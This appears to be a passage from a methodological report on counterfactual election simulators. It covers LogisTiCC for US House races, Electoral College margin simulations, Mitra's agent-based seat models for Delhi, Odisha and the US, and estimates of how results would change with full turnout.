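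Separating γ from ε lets the analyst simulate a rerun of an election that has already happened. If the model expected a Democrat to get 50% and the Democrat got 56%, some of the extra six points may be lasting strength (γ), which would carry over to a rerun, and some may be luck (ε), which wouldn't. If both parts have a standard deviation of four points, the best guess is that three of the six points would remain. The rerun then centers on 53%, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and the Democrat wins about 73% of the time. Centering the rerun on 56% would overstate this chance, and centering it on the original 50% would understate it.

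JudgeIt analyzes one election at a time, after a separate step that estimates how much of the variation is lasting. Fitting many elections together would have been difficult on 1990s computers.

The equation has no random national swing. The analyst can still move every district by a chosen amount, but the model treats the 435 House districts as 435 separate contests, with nothing unforeseen that affects them all. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* describes the 1994 model differently, as one that does include a random national swing, and puts it on the logistic scale:

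ln(v<sub>it</sub> / (1 − v<sub>it</sub>)) = α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

In this equation α<sub>i</sub> is the district's usual partisan lean and β<sub>t</sub> is the national swing. For a new map, the researchers estimated each district's lean by averaging the results of two past elections in each precinct, the small area that votes at one polling place, and adding up the precincts. They could not know β or ε for elections that had not taken place, so they estimated how much these terms vary by fitting the equation to past House elections. In that fit, they gave each district a new lean every decade because its boundaries change.

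### LogisTiCC

King, who helped to write the 1994 model, later joined Danny Ebanks and Jonathan Katz in building a replacement called LogisTiCC. The name is short for "additive logistic t model with contemporaneous correlations". On the logistic scale its equation is

ln(v<sub>it</sub> / (1 − v<sub>it</sub>)) = X<sub>it</sub>β<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> + η<sub>t</sub> + ω<sub>it</sub>

| Term | What it stands for | How it varies |
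|---|---|---|
| X<sub>it</sub>β<sub>t</sub> | Expected vote | The weights change a little from one election to the next |
| γ<sub>i</sub> | Lasting local difference | Normal, one value per district until the map changes |
| η<sub>t</sub> | National swing | Normal, one value per election for all districts |
| ω<sub>it</sub> | Local surprise | Student t, one value per district and election |

Letting the weights vary only a little from year to year allows the estimate for one year to use data from the others. The weight on the previous vote, for example, usually lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

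The Student t distribution has fatter tails than the bell curve, so it allows for events like DeLay's resignation. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how fat the tails are. With four degrees of freedom, a miss of more than four standard deviations happens about once in 200 tries, compared with once in 16,000 for the bell curve. About 48% of outcomes also fall within half a standard deviation of the center, compared with 38% for the bell curve. The model can therefore make fairly confident predictions for most districts while allowing for large misses in a few.

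The national swing has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logistic scale, or about five points in a close district. The lasting local difference has a standard deviation of 0.036, or about one point. Ebanks and colleagues conclude that national events matter more than five times as much as all the individual district campaigns put together. That seems too strong, because a campaign that went unusually well or badly in one year would mostly show up in ω, which the comparison leaves out and which is roughly as large as the national swing.

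Uncontested seats are a problem for any simulator, because a 100% to 0% vote gives little information about how the district would divide between two candidates. If a party fields a candidate in a district it previously skipped, its national vote rises even if nobody has changed their mind. *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* therefore estimates the average swing in contested districts rather than the swing in the total House vote. Uncontested seats made up 21% of the House in 1954 and 4% in 1996.

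Researchers have often dropped uncontested districts or assigned the unopposed party a fixed 75% of the vote. LogisTiCC instead estimates an "effective vote", the share each party would have received in a contested race, together with the rest of the model. It assumes only that the unopposed candidate would still have won. Most of the estimates are near 25% or 75%, so the fixed value was reasonable on average, but it didn't reflect the uncertainty in each district.

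### The test on House elections

Ebanks and colleagues compared the two models on 14,710 House contests from 1954 to 2020. They left out the first election after each redrawing of the maps, because districts then have no previous vote to use, and predicted the other 10,778 contests without data from the election being predicted. Where possible, they fitted the models only to earlier elections. Otherwise they used all the other elections, including later ones, and report that the choice made no material difference.

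Ebanks, Katz and King first counted results so extreme that a model gave them less than a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the model were accurate, about one should have turned up among 10,778 contests. The normal model had 58, with as many as ten in a single year, and LogisTiCC had none. *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once* (2023), an earlier draft, reported 61 for the normal model and one for LogisTiCC.

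For an ordinary district, LogisTiCC's 95% intervals contained the real result 95.1% of the time. The normal model's intervals contained too few of the real results in almost every year. The normal model was also worst at identifying close races. When it gave a district a 45%, 55% or 65% chance of a party getting between 45% and 55% of the vote, this happened less than 35% of the time.

The models differed most on the median seat, the middle one when all districts are ranked by their Democratic vote. The party that wins it controls the House. The normal model's 95% interval for this seat missed the real result in 20 of 27 elections, when one or two misses would be expected, while LogisTiCC's interval contained it in all 27.

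Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in their *Supplementary Appendix*, showed which features were responsible by building the model up in parts.

| Model | Elections where the interval contained the median seat's vote |
|---|---|
| Normal, no shared swing | 25% |
| Fat tails on the logistic scale, no shared swing | 40% |
| Normal, with shared swing and stable weights | 64% |
| Full LogisTiCC | 100% |

On average, LogisTiCC's intervals were about 1.4 times as wide as the normal model's for a single district but five times as wide for the median seat. The normal model has no swing shared across districts, so hundreds of local errors nearly cancel and the median seat hardly moves. As a result, the normal model implied that the party in control of the House would never lose it.

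The district result is the stronger evidence for LogisTiCC, because intervals that were too wide would have contained noticeably more than 95% of the districts, and intervals that were too narrow would have contained fewer. The perfect score on the median seat is less impressive. A national swing with a standard deviation of five points gives a 95% range of about ten points either way, and the median seat's vote has stayed between roughly 40% and 60% since the 1950s. Always forecasting "between 40% and 60%" would have done about as well. The test shows that the normal model's intervals were much too narrow, but 27 elections are too few to show whether LogisTiCC's range is the right width or somewhat too wide.

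The researchers also compared their intervals with ones from conformal inference, which assumes that future forecasting errors will be similar in size to past ones, but not that they follow a bell curve or any other shape. The two sets had about the same coverage. Conformal intervals can't replace the simulator, though, because they give a range only for the quantity chosen for prediction, while researchers can also use thousands of simulated elections to study seat totals, close races or partisan bias.

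### Which spread to use

The amount of random variation has changed over time. When LogisTiCC's expected result was a tie, about 65% of the possible results lay between 45% and 55% in the 1950s and 2020s, but only about 40% did in some of the years between. On a bell curve, the standard deviations would be about 5 and 9.5 points.

This change explains why incumbents were not much safer in the 1980s. The advantage a party gets from running its sitting member rose from about 2 points in the 1950s to about 10 in the late 1980s, and then fell back to 2. But results were also more scattered in the 1980s, which roughly canceled the effect of the larger advantage. The average chance of an incumbent losing stayed near 11% throughout, and near 21% for members of the president's party in midterm elections.

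Anyone simulating a counterfactual election has to choose one of these spreads. Using the 1980s figure for an election in the 2020s would make the result look much less certain than it should, and using the 2020s figure for a 1980s election would produce false confidence. There is no obvious choice for an election under conditions that have never existed, such as one in which every incumbent had to retire.

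Changing the conditions also raises the causal problem from the start of the report. Ebanks and colleagues say that the model can support causal and other counterfactual conclusions only "with appropriate additional assumptions". For instance, an analyst could set the incumbency variable to zero in every district and count the seats again, but this assumes that the weight on incumbency measures what would happen if the member left. That assumption may fail if some members do well partly because they chose districts, or years, that suited them.

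Even the 11% figure is partly counterfactual, because it measures how often members would lose if they ran again, and some died, retired or went to jail first. The researchers compared it with the chance that a winner no longer holds the seat after the next election, which requires no such guess. That chance was about two points higher, as you would expect if a few members leave for other reasons. The comparison is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the members who left would have done.

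### Close presidential elections in three models

Another way to check a simulated answer is to see whether different models agree. Geruso and Spears (2020) did this in *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, where they studied how often a small number of ballots would decide an American presidential election and whether the Electoral College was the reason. The states work like districts of unequal size because nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win.

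They used simulated elections from three sources: 40,000 from the *Economist*'s forecast for 2020, 40,000 from the website FiveThirtyEight's forecast, and 100,000 from a model they built with Ishaana Talesara from the 1988 to 2016 elections. For each simulated election, they calculated the smallest number of the winner's votes that officials would have to discard to change who won the presidency. The table assumes a turnout of 150 million.

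| Votes that would change the result | *Economist* | FiveThirtyEight | Model of 1988–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 in one state | 0.71% | 0.74% | 0.63% |
| Up to 15,000 in one state | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Up to 150,000 in one state | 21% | 23% | 18% |
| Up to 150,000 across three states | 38% | 39% | 35% |

The models agree here because the answer depends mostly on how close the decisive state is to a tie. They disagree about much else, including the likely spread of the national vote.

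Geruso and Spears illustrate this with three imaginary states of 10,000 voters each, where each state's vote share has a standard deviation of two points. If the expected Democratic shares are 45%, 51% and 57%, the average margin is 179 votes in the middle state under an Electoral College and 374 votes in a national count. If the expected shares are 37%, 54% and 62%, the national share is the same, but the average Electoral College margin rises to 403 votes. An electoral college therefore makes close results more likely only if its decisive state is closely divided, not simply because it has many states that could each have a narrow result.

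The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it looks. All three describe recent politics, and Geruso and Spears took two points off the Democrats' share in both forecasts after seeing that the 2020 polls had overstated it. Without that correction, the risk was somewhat lower. The choice of period matters more than the correction. The chance that 150,000 votes or fewer in one state would decide the election is 18% in the model of 1988–2016, but 8% in a version that covers 1964–2016.

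The same problem affects their comparison with history. Since 1836, margins of less than 0.02% of the national vote in a single state have decided four elections (1876, 1884, 1916 and 2000), or about 9% of the total. The three recent models put the chance of such a result at 8% to 10%, and Geruso and Spears take this as a sign that those elections were not flukes. But their models for separate historical periods put the chance at 2% to 7%. Over the 35 elections in those periods, that implies one or two such results, rather than four. The recent models may match the long record partly by luck.

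The evidence that a national popular vote would produce fewer such results is stronger. In the simulated elections, the national vote was almost a hundred times less likely to be that close than the Electoral College result. This isn't conclusive, because the candidates in those elections were campaigning for swing states. Under a national vote they would campaign differently, and the parties might end up closer together.

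Geruso and Spears therefore asked instead how closely matched the parties would have to be for a national vote to carry the same risk. They assumed that the vote share follows a bell curve centered on a tie, and centering it there favors close results. To match the 5% chance of a margin under 0.01%, the standard deviation of the vote share would have to be 0.076 points, or a little over 100,000 votes. A candidate would then almost never win more than 50.5% of the two-party vote.

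They compared this with American elections for governor and senator, where the standard deviation is usually above ten points. Presidential elections are much closer, so the comparison favors their argument, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. With a standard deviation of only two points around a perfect tie, the chance of so narrow a national margin would be about 0.2%, less than a twentieth of the chance under the Electoral College. The simulations can't show how candidates would campaign for a national vote, but a change in campaigning would have to make the parties almost exactly equal in every election to reverse the result.

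## Fitting a voter-by-voter simulator and changing where supporters live

The simulators described so far adjust district results up or down. An agent-based simulator starts with individual voters instead. The analyst writes rules for how each artificial voter (or "agent") chooses a party or ends up in a district, runs the rules for everyone, and counts the votes. Because these rules can move voters between districts, which a swing rule can't do, the analyst can estimate how many seats a party would have won if the same number of supporters had lived in different places.

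Sobkowicz (2016), in *Quantitative Agent Based Model of Opinion Dynamics*, modeled how emotion and information changed people's opinions in Poland, and compared the output with polls and elections between 2005 and 2015. When a third party broke up the country's two-party contest in 2015, he extended the model to allow for newcomers. *Effect of Electoral Seat Bias on Political Polarization* (2026) uses artificial electorates to study how a system that favors some parties affects voters' polarization in the long run. Some newer simulators, such as *FlockVote* (2025), use a language model to simulate each voter, but the agents in this section follow fixed rules.

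Adway Mitra built his 2022 model partly so that policy-makers could explore the effects of different vote shares and settlement patterns. He adjusted it until it reproduced real Indian and American elections, then changed where the parties' supporters lived. In *Exploring Fairness in District-based Multi-party Elections under different Voting Rules*, Mitra (2022) used a similar simulator to compare voting rules. He found that letting people name two choices makes results less lopsided between the supporters of different parties, though this finding is only as reliable as the simulated elections behind it.

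### Two rules for placing voters

Mitra's two main models take each party's total vote and the number of voters in each district as given. They simulate only how each party's votes are spread across districts.

In the **District-wise Polarization Model**, the voters in a district choose one after another. Each either copies the district or follows the country, so the chance that the next voter picks party *k* is

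P(party k) = γ × (k's share of the district's votes so far) + (1 − γ) × (k's overall share)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a party has 40% of the vote overall but 60% of the votes so far in one district. If γ is 0.9, the next voter there chooses it with a probability of 58%. If γ is 0.2, the probability is 44%. With a high γ, small early leads can grow, and different districts become strongholds of different parties. With a low γ, every district looks like the whole country, and the most popular party wins almost everywhere.

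Under this formula, some voters always follow the country, so a district drifts slowly back toward the national shares as more people vote. The same γ therefore produces less variety among large districts than among small ones, which means γ partly reflects district size as well as how voters behave.

The **Party-wise Concentration Model** works the other way around. Each voter already supports a party, and the program then chooses a district:

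P(district s) = η<sub>k</sub> × (fraction of k's voters so far who are in s) + (1 − η<sub>k</sub>) × (1 / number of districts)

Each party has its own η. If one of 70 districts already holds 10% of a party's supporters, the simulator places the next supporter there about 9% of the time when η is 0.9, and 1.4% of the time when η is 0. A high η therefore concentrates a party's supporters in certain districts.

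In both models, the program stops giving a party votes once the party reaches its real total, and stops adding voters to a district once it is full. Placing voters by counting party supporters imitates the way people settle near others like themselves, although nobody chooses a home that way.

His other models are variations on these ideas:

- The District-wise Model draws each district's party shares at random around the overall shares. It has nothing to adjust.
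- In the Elector Community Model, the voters in a district form groups, and large groups attract more members. Each group then votes as a bloc, usually for a party that other groups already support.
- The Social Identity Model gives every voter a community that clusters in certain districts. Each community likes, dislikes or is neutral toward each party, individuals vary around their community's view, and neighbors can influence one another. This model produces the parties' total votes as well as their seats.

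### The same votes, from 42 seats to 78

Mitra first ran the models on an invented country with a million voters, 100 districts and three parties. In one set of runs, party A has 40% of the vote, B has 35% and C has 25%. The table shows the average number of seats over 100 runs of the Party-wise Concentration Model, where "crowded" means an η of 0.99 and "spread" means 0.5.

| A's voters | B's voters | C's voters | A's seats | B's seats | C's seats |
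|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | Spread | Crowded | 42 | 41 | 18 |
| Crowded | Crowded | Spread | 44 | 35 | 21 |
| Crowded | Spread | Spread | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Spread | Crowded | Crowded | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Spread | Crowded | Spread | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Spread | Spread | Crowded | 78 | 2 | 20 |

A's vote is the same in every row, but its seats range from 42 to 78. In the third row it comes second in seats because its supporters are concentrated in fewer than half the districts, and B beats C in the others. If all three parties' voters are spread out, A wins nearly every seat. If all three are concentrated, each party's share of seats is close to its share of votes.

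The contrast was even sharper in the Social Identity Model. With three communities, the larger ones favoring one party and the smaller ones another, a third party that no community as a whole favored or opposed won 32% of the vote but no seats. With five communities, it won 31% of the vote and 35 seats.

These results show what can happen, but we need to give the model data to tell which row is closest to any real country.

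### Searching for settings that match

A statistician would usually write down the probability that a given setting produces the observed result, called the likelihood, and look for settings that make it high. Here each voter influences the ones who come after, and nobody can write the likelihood in a usable form. Mitra therefore uses approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), a method that population geneticists were already using around 2000. It replaces the formula with trial and error:

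1. Draw some settings at random from a plausible range.
2. Simulate the election with them.
3. Reduce the result to a few summary statistics. Mitra uses each party's seats, each party's average share across districts, and the mean and standard deviation of the winners' shares.
4. Compare these with the same statistics from the real election. Keep the settings if the two are close, and discard them otherwise.

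The search is slow because most draws fail. Mitra speeds it up by making a limited number of draws, then trying more settings near the best few. Mitra (2021), in *Electoral David-vs-Goliath*, also trained a classifier to predict whether a setting should go up or down, and used it to find a starting point for the search.

At the end he keeps only the setting whose simulation came closest to the real election. This loses one of the main benefits of ABC, which normally produces a collection of settings that fit. The spread of that collection shows how uncertain the settings remain given the data.

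Keeping the closest run also makes it easier for a model to match the real result by luck. Suppose a model's average for the leading party is 10 seats too low, with a standard deviation of 10 seats between runs. A single run then matches the party's actual seat total about 2.4% of the time, but at least one of 100 runs matches it about 91% of the time. Matching several statistics at once is harder, but running a noisy model many times still makes a chance match more likely.

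Mitra measured the noise by running each setting 50 times. The standard deviation of a party's seat count was at most 3 in the polarization model and 3.5 in the concentration model. In the community model, which Mitra calls unstable, it was usually 8 to 10 and could reach 15 for the top two parties. Two runs of that model with identical settings could easily differ by 20 seats.

### Delhi, Odisha and the United States

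About 9 million people vote in Delhi's assembly elections, which fill 70 seats and have three main parties. The table gives votes and seats for the first, second and third parties, and the seats each fitted model produced.

| Election | Votes (%) | Real seats | Polarization model | Community model | Concentration model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 33, 30, 25 | 34, 28, 8 | 35, 25, 10 | 34, 28, 8 | 34, 27, 9 |
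| 2015 | 54, 32, 10 | 67, 3, 0 | 68, 2, 0 | 67, 3, 0 | 67, 3, 0 |
| 2020 | 54, 39, 5 | 62, 8, 0 | 60, 10, 0 | 62, 8, 0 | 62, 8, 0 |

The state of Odisha held two elections at the same time in 2019, and Mitra analyzed both over the same 147 districts. In one, the three parties won 48%, 34% and 18% of the vote and carried 114, 23 and 10 districts. In the other, they won 45%, 40% and 15% of the vote and carried 88, 52 and 7 districts. The concentration model reproduced both results exactly. The polarization model came within seven districts for every party.

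Mitra could also give the Social Identity Model real information for Odisha, because a post-election survey had recorded how five communities felt about the three parties. The closest simulation of the first election gave the parties 51%, 31% and 18% of the vote and 113, 28 and 6 districts. This match is more impressive than the others because the model had to produce the votes as well. For the second election, it gave the third party no districts instead of seven. Adding the influence of neighbors made the match worse.

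For the American presidential elections, Mitra counted 56 states and districts, including the congressional districts of Maine and Nebraska, and ignored smaller parties. In 2016 Hillary Clinton had 51% of the two-party vote but carried only 22 of the 56. Mitra reports that only the concentration model could produce a result where the party with fewer votes wins more places. The best settings were 0.99 for the Democrats and 0.02 for the Republicans, so Democrats crowded together while Republicans spread out. With both parties at 0.99, the split became 28 to 28.

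The best settings for 2020 were 0.95 for the Democrats and 0.5 for the Republicans. Joe Biden and Donald Trump each carried 28 of the 56 contests, and Mitra found that equal concentration could have produced a major Democratic victory. So equal concentration gives a tie with 51% of the vote and a major victory with 52%. Some of that difference may be chance, because states vary so much in size that results differ between runs with the same settings. Mitra ran each setting ten times and chose the most likely result.

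### How much the matches prove

All of these models except the Social Identity Model started from the true overall vote. Mitra also chose new settings for each election, using the result the model was supposed to reproduce. The tables therefore show, as he says, that the models can produce realistic results, but they contain no prediction that could have failed.

In a three-party contest, the seat totals contain only two independent numbers, because the third follows from the size of the assembly. The concentration model has three settings, so a close match isn't surprising. The polarization model, as Mitra fitted it, has only one setting and still came within three seats for every party in Delhi, which is stronger evidence for the model.

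His paper also gives two versions of the real 2013 result, 34, 28 and 8 in one table and 32, 30 and 8 in another. The concentration model came within a seat of the first, and the Social Identity Model, with five made-up communities and random likes and dislikes, came within a seat of the second. When a group of models can match both a result and a slightly wrong copy of it, a close match is weak evidence of which model is right.

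The fitted settings provide some evidence in Mitra's favor. In Delhi, the polarization model's γ was 0.89, 0.86 and 0.87. Mitra and Dey (2023), in *Evaluating District-based Election Surveys with Synthetic Dirichlet Likelihood*, found that values around 0.9 worked best in four other Indian states. A setting that measures something lasting about how people vote should stay about the same, as γ does here.

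Mitra numbers the parties by finishing order, which changed in Delhi, so the concentration settings there look erratic unless you follow each party. The Bharatiya Janata Party came first in 2013 and second in the next two elections, while the Aam Aadmi Party rose from second to first. The Bharatiya Janata Party's settings were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.80, and the Aam Aadmi Party's were 0.55, 0.74 and 0.72. The settings are fairly stable for the older party and less so for the Aam Aadmi Party, which fought its first election in 2013.

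But a stable setting doesn't show that the model can predict results. One way to test that would have been to fix γ at its 2013 value, enter the 2015 vote shares and compare the simulated seats with the real ones. The two elections in Odisha offered an even cleaner test, because they took place on the same day, with the same people living in the same homes. Settings that describe where people live should therefore carry over from one election to the other, except for people who voted for different parties in the two.

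### Same fit, different counterfactual

For his counterfactuals in India, Mitra set the models to strong polarization or concentration for every party, mostly with values of 0.99. The next table shows how many seats the leading party gets.

| Election | Real seats | After fitting, all three models | Polarization model, changed | Community model, changed | Concentration model, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
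| Delhi 2013 | 34 | 34 to 35 | 24 | 23 | 28 |
| Delhi 2015 | 67 | 67 to 68 | 37 | 38 | 49 |
| Delhi 2020 | 62 | 60 to 62 | 38 | 40 | 43 |
| Odisha 2019, first election | 114 | 110 to 114 | 57 | 69 | 81 |

The models give similar results for the elections that happened but different results for the counterfactual ones, which is the same problem as with King and Zeng's line and curve. In the counterfactual for Delhi in 2015, the leading party keeps a comfortable majority in one model and a bare majority in the other two. In the one for the first Odisha election, the leading party has a majority in one model and falls short in the others.

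In *Dirichlet-Swing*, Mitra (2026) fitted two of the models to the 2017 election in the state of Gujarat, where the leading party won 53% of the seats with 49% of the vote. Both models reproduced the 53%. But when he spread out every party's supporters, the leader won 71% of the 182 seats (about 129) in the polarization model and 97% (about 177) in the concentration model.

For Gujarat in 2022, the same change gave the leader 99% of the seats in one model and 100% in the other. The party had 56% of the vote to its nearest rival's 30%, so almost any way of spreading people out would give it every seat. Counterfactuals like this are safe because they barely depend on the model. People tend to argue about closer contests, like 2017.

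The models disagree partly because a value of 0.99 means something different in each, so "everyone is concentrated" describes a different distribution of supporters each time. In the changed version of Delhi's 2015 election, the average winner has 64% of the district's vote in the concentration model, 71% in the polarization model and 87% in the community model, compared with 55% in the real election. A fairer comparison would define the change by something measurable, such as a particular increase in how much each party's share varies between districts, and then find the settings that produce it in each model.

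The counterfactuals in these tables also make very little use of the fitting. When Mitra sets everything to 0.99, he discards the settings he found by matching the real election and keeps only the vote totals, the number of voters and the number of districts. The good match therefore can't support the counterfactual number.

The American example has the same weakness. The fitted value for the Democrats was already 0.99, so only the Republican setting changes, from 0.02 to 0.99. Once the two settings are equal, the model treats the parties identically, so parties with 51% and 49% of the vote should each carry about half of the places. You'd expect a 28 to 28 split from this symmetry alone, without knowing anything about where Americans live.

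The separate settings for each party are also hard to interpret when there are only two parties. If Democrats have 60% in a state, Republicans have 40%, so the two parties' shares vary from state to state by exactly the same amount. But the shape of that variation can differ between them. For example, Democrats could win a few states by huge margins and lose many others narrowly. Saying that Republicans "spread out" while Democrats "crowd together" loosely describes this shape, and changing the Republican setting alters the whole pattern for both parties.

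Mitra's count of states gives California the same weight as Wyoming, so a 28 to 28 tie could occur alongside a clear Electoral College win for either candidate.

### Later tests and what is still missing

*Dirichlet-Swing* comes closer to a real test. Mitra started from the full results of one election, entered the true overall vote shares of the next, and simulated the second election district by district. He used Gujarat's 2017 results to simulate 2022, and West Bengal's 2019 results to simulate 2021.

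His more successful method estimates what fraction of each party's old voters stay loyal and what fraction move to each rival. It draws these fractions at random for each district, so a party can lose votes overall and still gain in some places. In Gujarat, the second party lost 12 points overall but gained in 13% of districts. Uniform swing alone can't reproduce this, but uniform swing plus a random change in each district can.

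The simulations gave the real winner an average probability of 84% in Gujarat and 81% in West Bengal. These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. Mitra doesn't report how well uniform swing would have done, but his data allow two simpler comparisons.

| Method | Gujarat 2022 | West Bengal 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra's best simulation | 84% | 81% |
| Every district keeps its previous winner | 55% | 70% |
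| The leading party wins every district | 88% | 75% |

In Gujarat, the simulation did worse than predicting that the most popular party would win everywhere. In West Bengal, it did better than both rules, though not by a wide margin over the second. Mitra also used the results of the later elections to compare several values of the setting that controls how much districts differ, so these elections were not a fully independent test of the model.

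The same paper also checks how often neighboring districts elect the same party, which the fitting had ignored. In West Bengal in 2019, 73% of neighboring pairs did, but only 47% did in the polarization and concentration models, even though both models had come close to the real seat totals. Letting each district's neighbors influence it raised the figure to 57% in the polarization model and 69% in the concentration model, but the polarization model then made neighboring districts' vote shares far too similar.

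The basic models have no map, although Mitra presents the exercise as a way to see the impact of district boundaries. They assign voters to numbered districts, and it may be impossible to draw real boundaries that would produce the simulated pattern. A better way to study the effect of boundaries would be to keep voters in their real homes and redraw the lines around them.

Mitra and Dey improve on keeping one best match by simulating surveys as well as elections, and calculating how plausible many different outcomes are given several survey results. This is valuable in a case like Tripura, a small state with 60 seats, where the leading party won 55% of the seats with 42% of the vote. The polarization model couldn't reproduce this result with any setting, because the third party's support was extremely uneven.

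With the concentration model, the two most plausible outcomes were almost equally likely. The leading party had 41% of the vote in both, but it won 55 of the 60 seats in one and 26 in the other, where it came second. The 55-seat outcome was the slightly better match, so an analyst who reported only the best match would have announced a landslide.

A stronger design would apply this approach to the counterfactual. For each model that can reproduce the known election reasonably well, the analyst would keep every setting that does so and run the change through all of them. The answer would be a range, which for Gujarat in 2017 would cover at least 71% to 97%. That is wide, but it reflects the uncertainty in the answer. The analyst could narrow it by dropping models that fail to predict elections they weren't fitted to, much as Ebanks, Katz and King tested LogisTiCC against the older normal model.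 Indian state elections could supply hundreds of districts at a time for such a test, and Mitra's models already run on them.

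## Changing who votes

Mitra's counterfactuals kept each party's total vote and moved its supporters between districts. An analyst can also leave everyone where they live and change which of them vote, to estimate what would happen if voting were compulsory, if 16-year-olds could vote, or if people with criminal records got their voting rights back. The analyst then has to add people who did not vote in the real election, so there is no count of their preferences.

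### Adding up the groups

Most simulations of this kind use post-stratification, the step in the British pollsters' MRP models that adds up groups of people (women under 30 without a degree, for example) in the proportions that live in each district. With turnout included, a party's share of the vote in district *d* is

share<sub>d</sub> = Σ (N<sub>dg</sub> × t<sub>g</sub> × s<sub>g</sub>) / Σ (N<sub>dg</sub> × t<sub>g</sub>)

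where N<sub>dg</sub> is the number of people from group *g* in the district, t<sub>g</sub> is the group's turnout, s<sub>g</sub> is the party's support in the group, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. The top line counts the party's votes and the bottom line counts everyone's.

Here is a district with two groups.

| | Adults | Turnout | Support among voters | Votes cast | Votes for the party |
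|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60,000 | 70% | 55% | 42,000 | 23,100 |
| Group 2 | 40,000 | 40% | 45% | 16,000 | 7,200 |
| District | 100,000 | 58% | 52.2% | 58,000 | 30,300 |

The party wins with 52.2%. To simulate full turnout, the analyst sets both turnout rates to 100%. The party then gets 33,000 votes from group 1 and 18,000 from group 2, or 51.0% of the total, and still wins.

But this assumes that the nonvoters in each group have the same preferences as the voters. If only 35% of group 2's 24,000 nonvoters support the party, it gets 7,200 + 8,400 = 15,600 votes from that group and 48,600 overall, so it loses with 48.6%. To win, it needs the support of about 41% of those nonvoters, only four points below its support among group 2's voters.

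Both versions reproduce the real result exactly, so the official count can't show which one is right.

A short formula is useful for judging any claim about full turnout. If *T* is the overall turnout,

change in the party's share = (1 − T) × (share among nonvoters − share among voters)

If turnout is 64% and a party's support is five points higher among nonvoters than among voters, adding all the nonvoters would raise its share by only 1.8 points. If turnout is 40%, as in many midterm elections, the same gap would add three points.

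People in a narrowly defined group are more alike, but a survey may include only a handful of them. Multilevel regression, the other step in MRP, deals with this by pulling the estimates for small groups toward the average for similar ones. For example, if similar groups average 50% support for a party, with a standard deviation of five points, and eight of ten people surveyed in a group support it, the best estimate for that group is about 53%. If 800 of 1,000 do, it is about 77%. This improves estimates from small samples, but it can't help if the nonvoters who answer surveys differ from those who don't.

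### Senate races and presidential elections

Journalists and politicians have often assumed that higher turnout would help the Democrats, because poorer, younger and nonwhite Americans vote less. Citrin, Schickler and Sides (2003) tested this in *What if Everyone Voted* by simulating US Senate elections with universal turnout. They used exit polls (interviews with people leaving polling places) to see how people in each state had voted, and census data to see who hadn't voted. From these they estimated how the nonvoters would have voted.

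Nonvoters were generally more Democratic than voters, but few races were close, so very few results changed. In a radio interview that WOSU (2018) published, Schickler later estimated the average effect at one or two points for the Democrats. He said that was enough to tip the 2000 presidential election but not to give the Democrats a permanent majority.

The spread of results in statewide races makes this easy to believe. Geruso and Spears gave a standard deviation of ten points for such races. With that spread, even if the average Senate race were a tie, the Democrat would end up less than 1.5 points short of half the vote in only about 6% of races, or about two in a year with 33 Senate races.

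Sides, Schickler and Citrin refined the method in *If Everyone Had Voted, Would Bubba and Dubya Have Won* and applied it to the presidential elections from 1992 to 2004. They again found little sign that universal turnout would greatly change competition between the parties. Nonvoters were only slightly more Democratic than voters in most states, but the gap was consistently large in a few, such as Texas.

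An exit poll contains no nonvoters, so both studies had to simulate nonvoters' preferences from those of similar voters. The 51.0% in the example came from the same assumption, that nonvoters would vote as similar voters did, which probably makes nonvoters look too much like voters. Some surveys avoid the problem by interviewing nonvoters.

One of these is the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, which asked people which candidate they preferred even if they had not voted. The political scientist Bernard Fraga added the nonvoters' preferences to the votes of 2016 and found that Hillary Clinton would have beaten Donald Trump, the New York Times reported. She still would not have won Wisconsin, Michigan or Pennsylvania, the three states usually blamed for her defeat. Many white people who preferred Trump had stayed home too. Clinton would instead have gained Florida, North Carolina and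 Texas, whose 82 electoral votes would have cut Trump's total from 306 to 224.

The Texas result is surprising because Trump won the state by nine points. Only about half of eligible Texans voted, so for Clinton to win with full turnout, nonvoters must have preferred her by at least about nine points. The large gap that Sides and colleagues had found there in earlier elections makes this more plausible.

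*The Economist does Mister P* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses an *Economist* article that used MRP (nicknamed "Mister P") to estimate what would change if the United States made voting mandatory. The article also concluded that Clinton would probably have become president. This estimate and the earlier one aren't independent evidence, because both used the same survey, which had 64,600 respondents in 2016. If the survey's nonvoters favored Clinton more than nonvoters in general did, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

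### The people who stayed home in 2024

The Pew Research Center study that gave Trump a four-point lead over Kamala Harris among the nonvoters of 2024 is stronger than most because it did not rely on people's word about whether they had voted. Its researchers looked for 8,942 citizens in three commercial lists that compile official turnout records, one serving mainly Republican campaigns, one mainly Democratic ones, and one nonpartisan. They found 94% of them in at least one list. They counted 7,100 as voters because these people said they had voted and a record agreed. The other 1,842 were nonvoters, including those who claimed to have voted but had no record of it. (Utah lets residents keep their records private, so there the researchers accepted people's answers.)

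Nonvoters are harder to reach than voters, and they made up 21% of the sample but 36% of eligible adults. The researchers corrected for this by giving each nonvoter about twice as much weight as a voter. They also adjusted the weights until the sample matched the official turnout and popular vote exactly. This ties voters' answers to a real count, but there is no count of which candidates nonvoters preferred, so the weighting could leave errors in their answers uncorrected.

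The margin of sampling error for nonvoters was 2.8 points on each percentage, or about five points on Trump's four-point lead. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from a one-point lead for Harris to a nine-point lead for Trump. Harris needed to lead among nonvoters by about 2.7 points to win the national vote at full turnout, which is slightly more than sampling error alone would give her.

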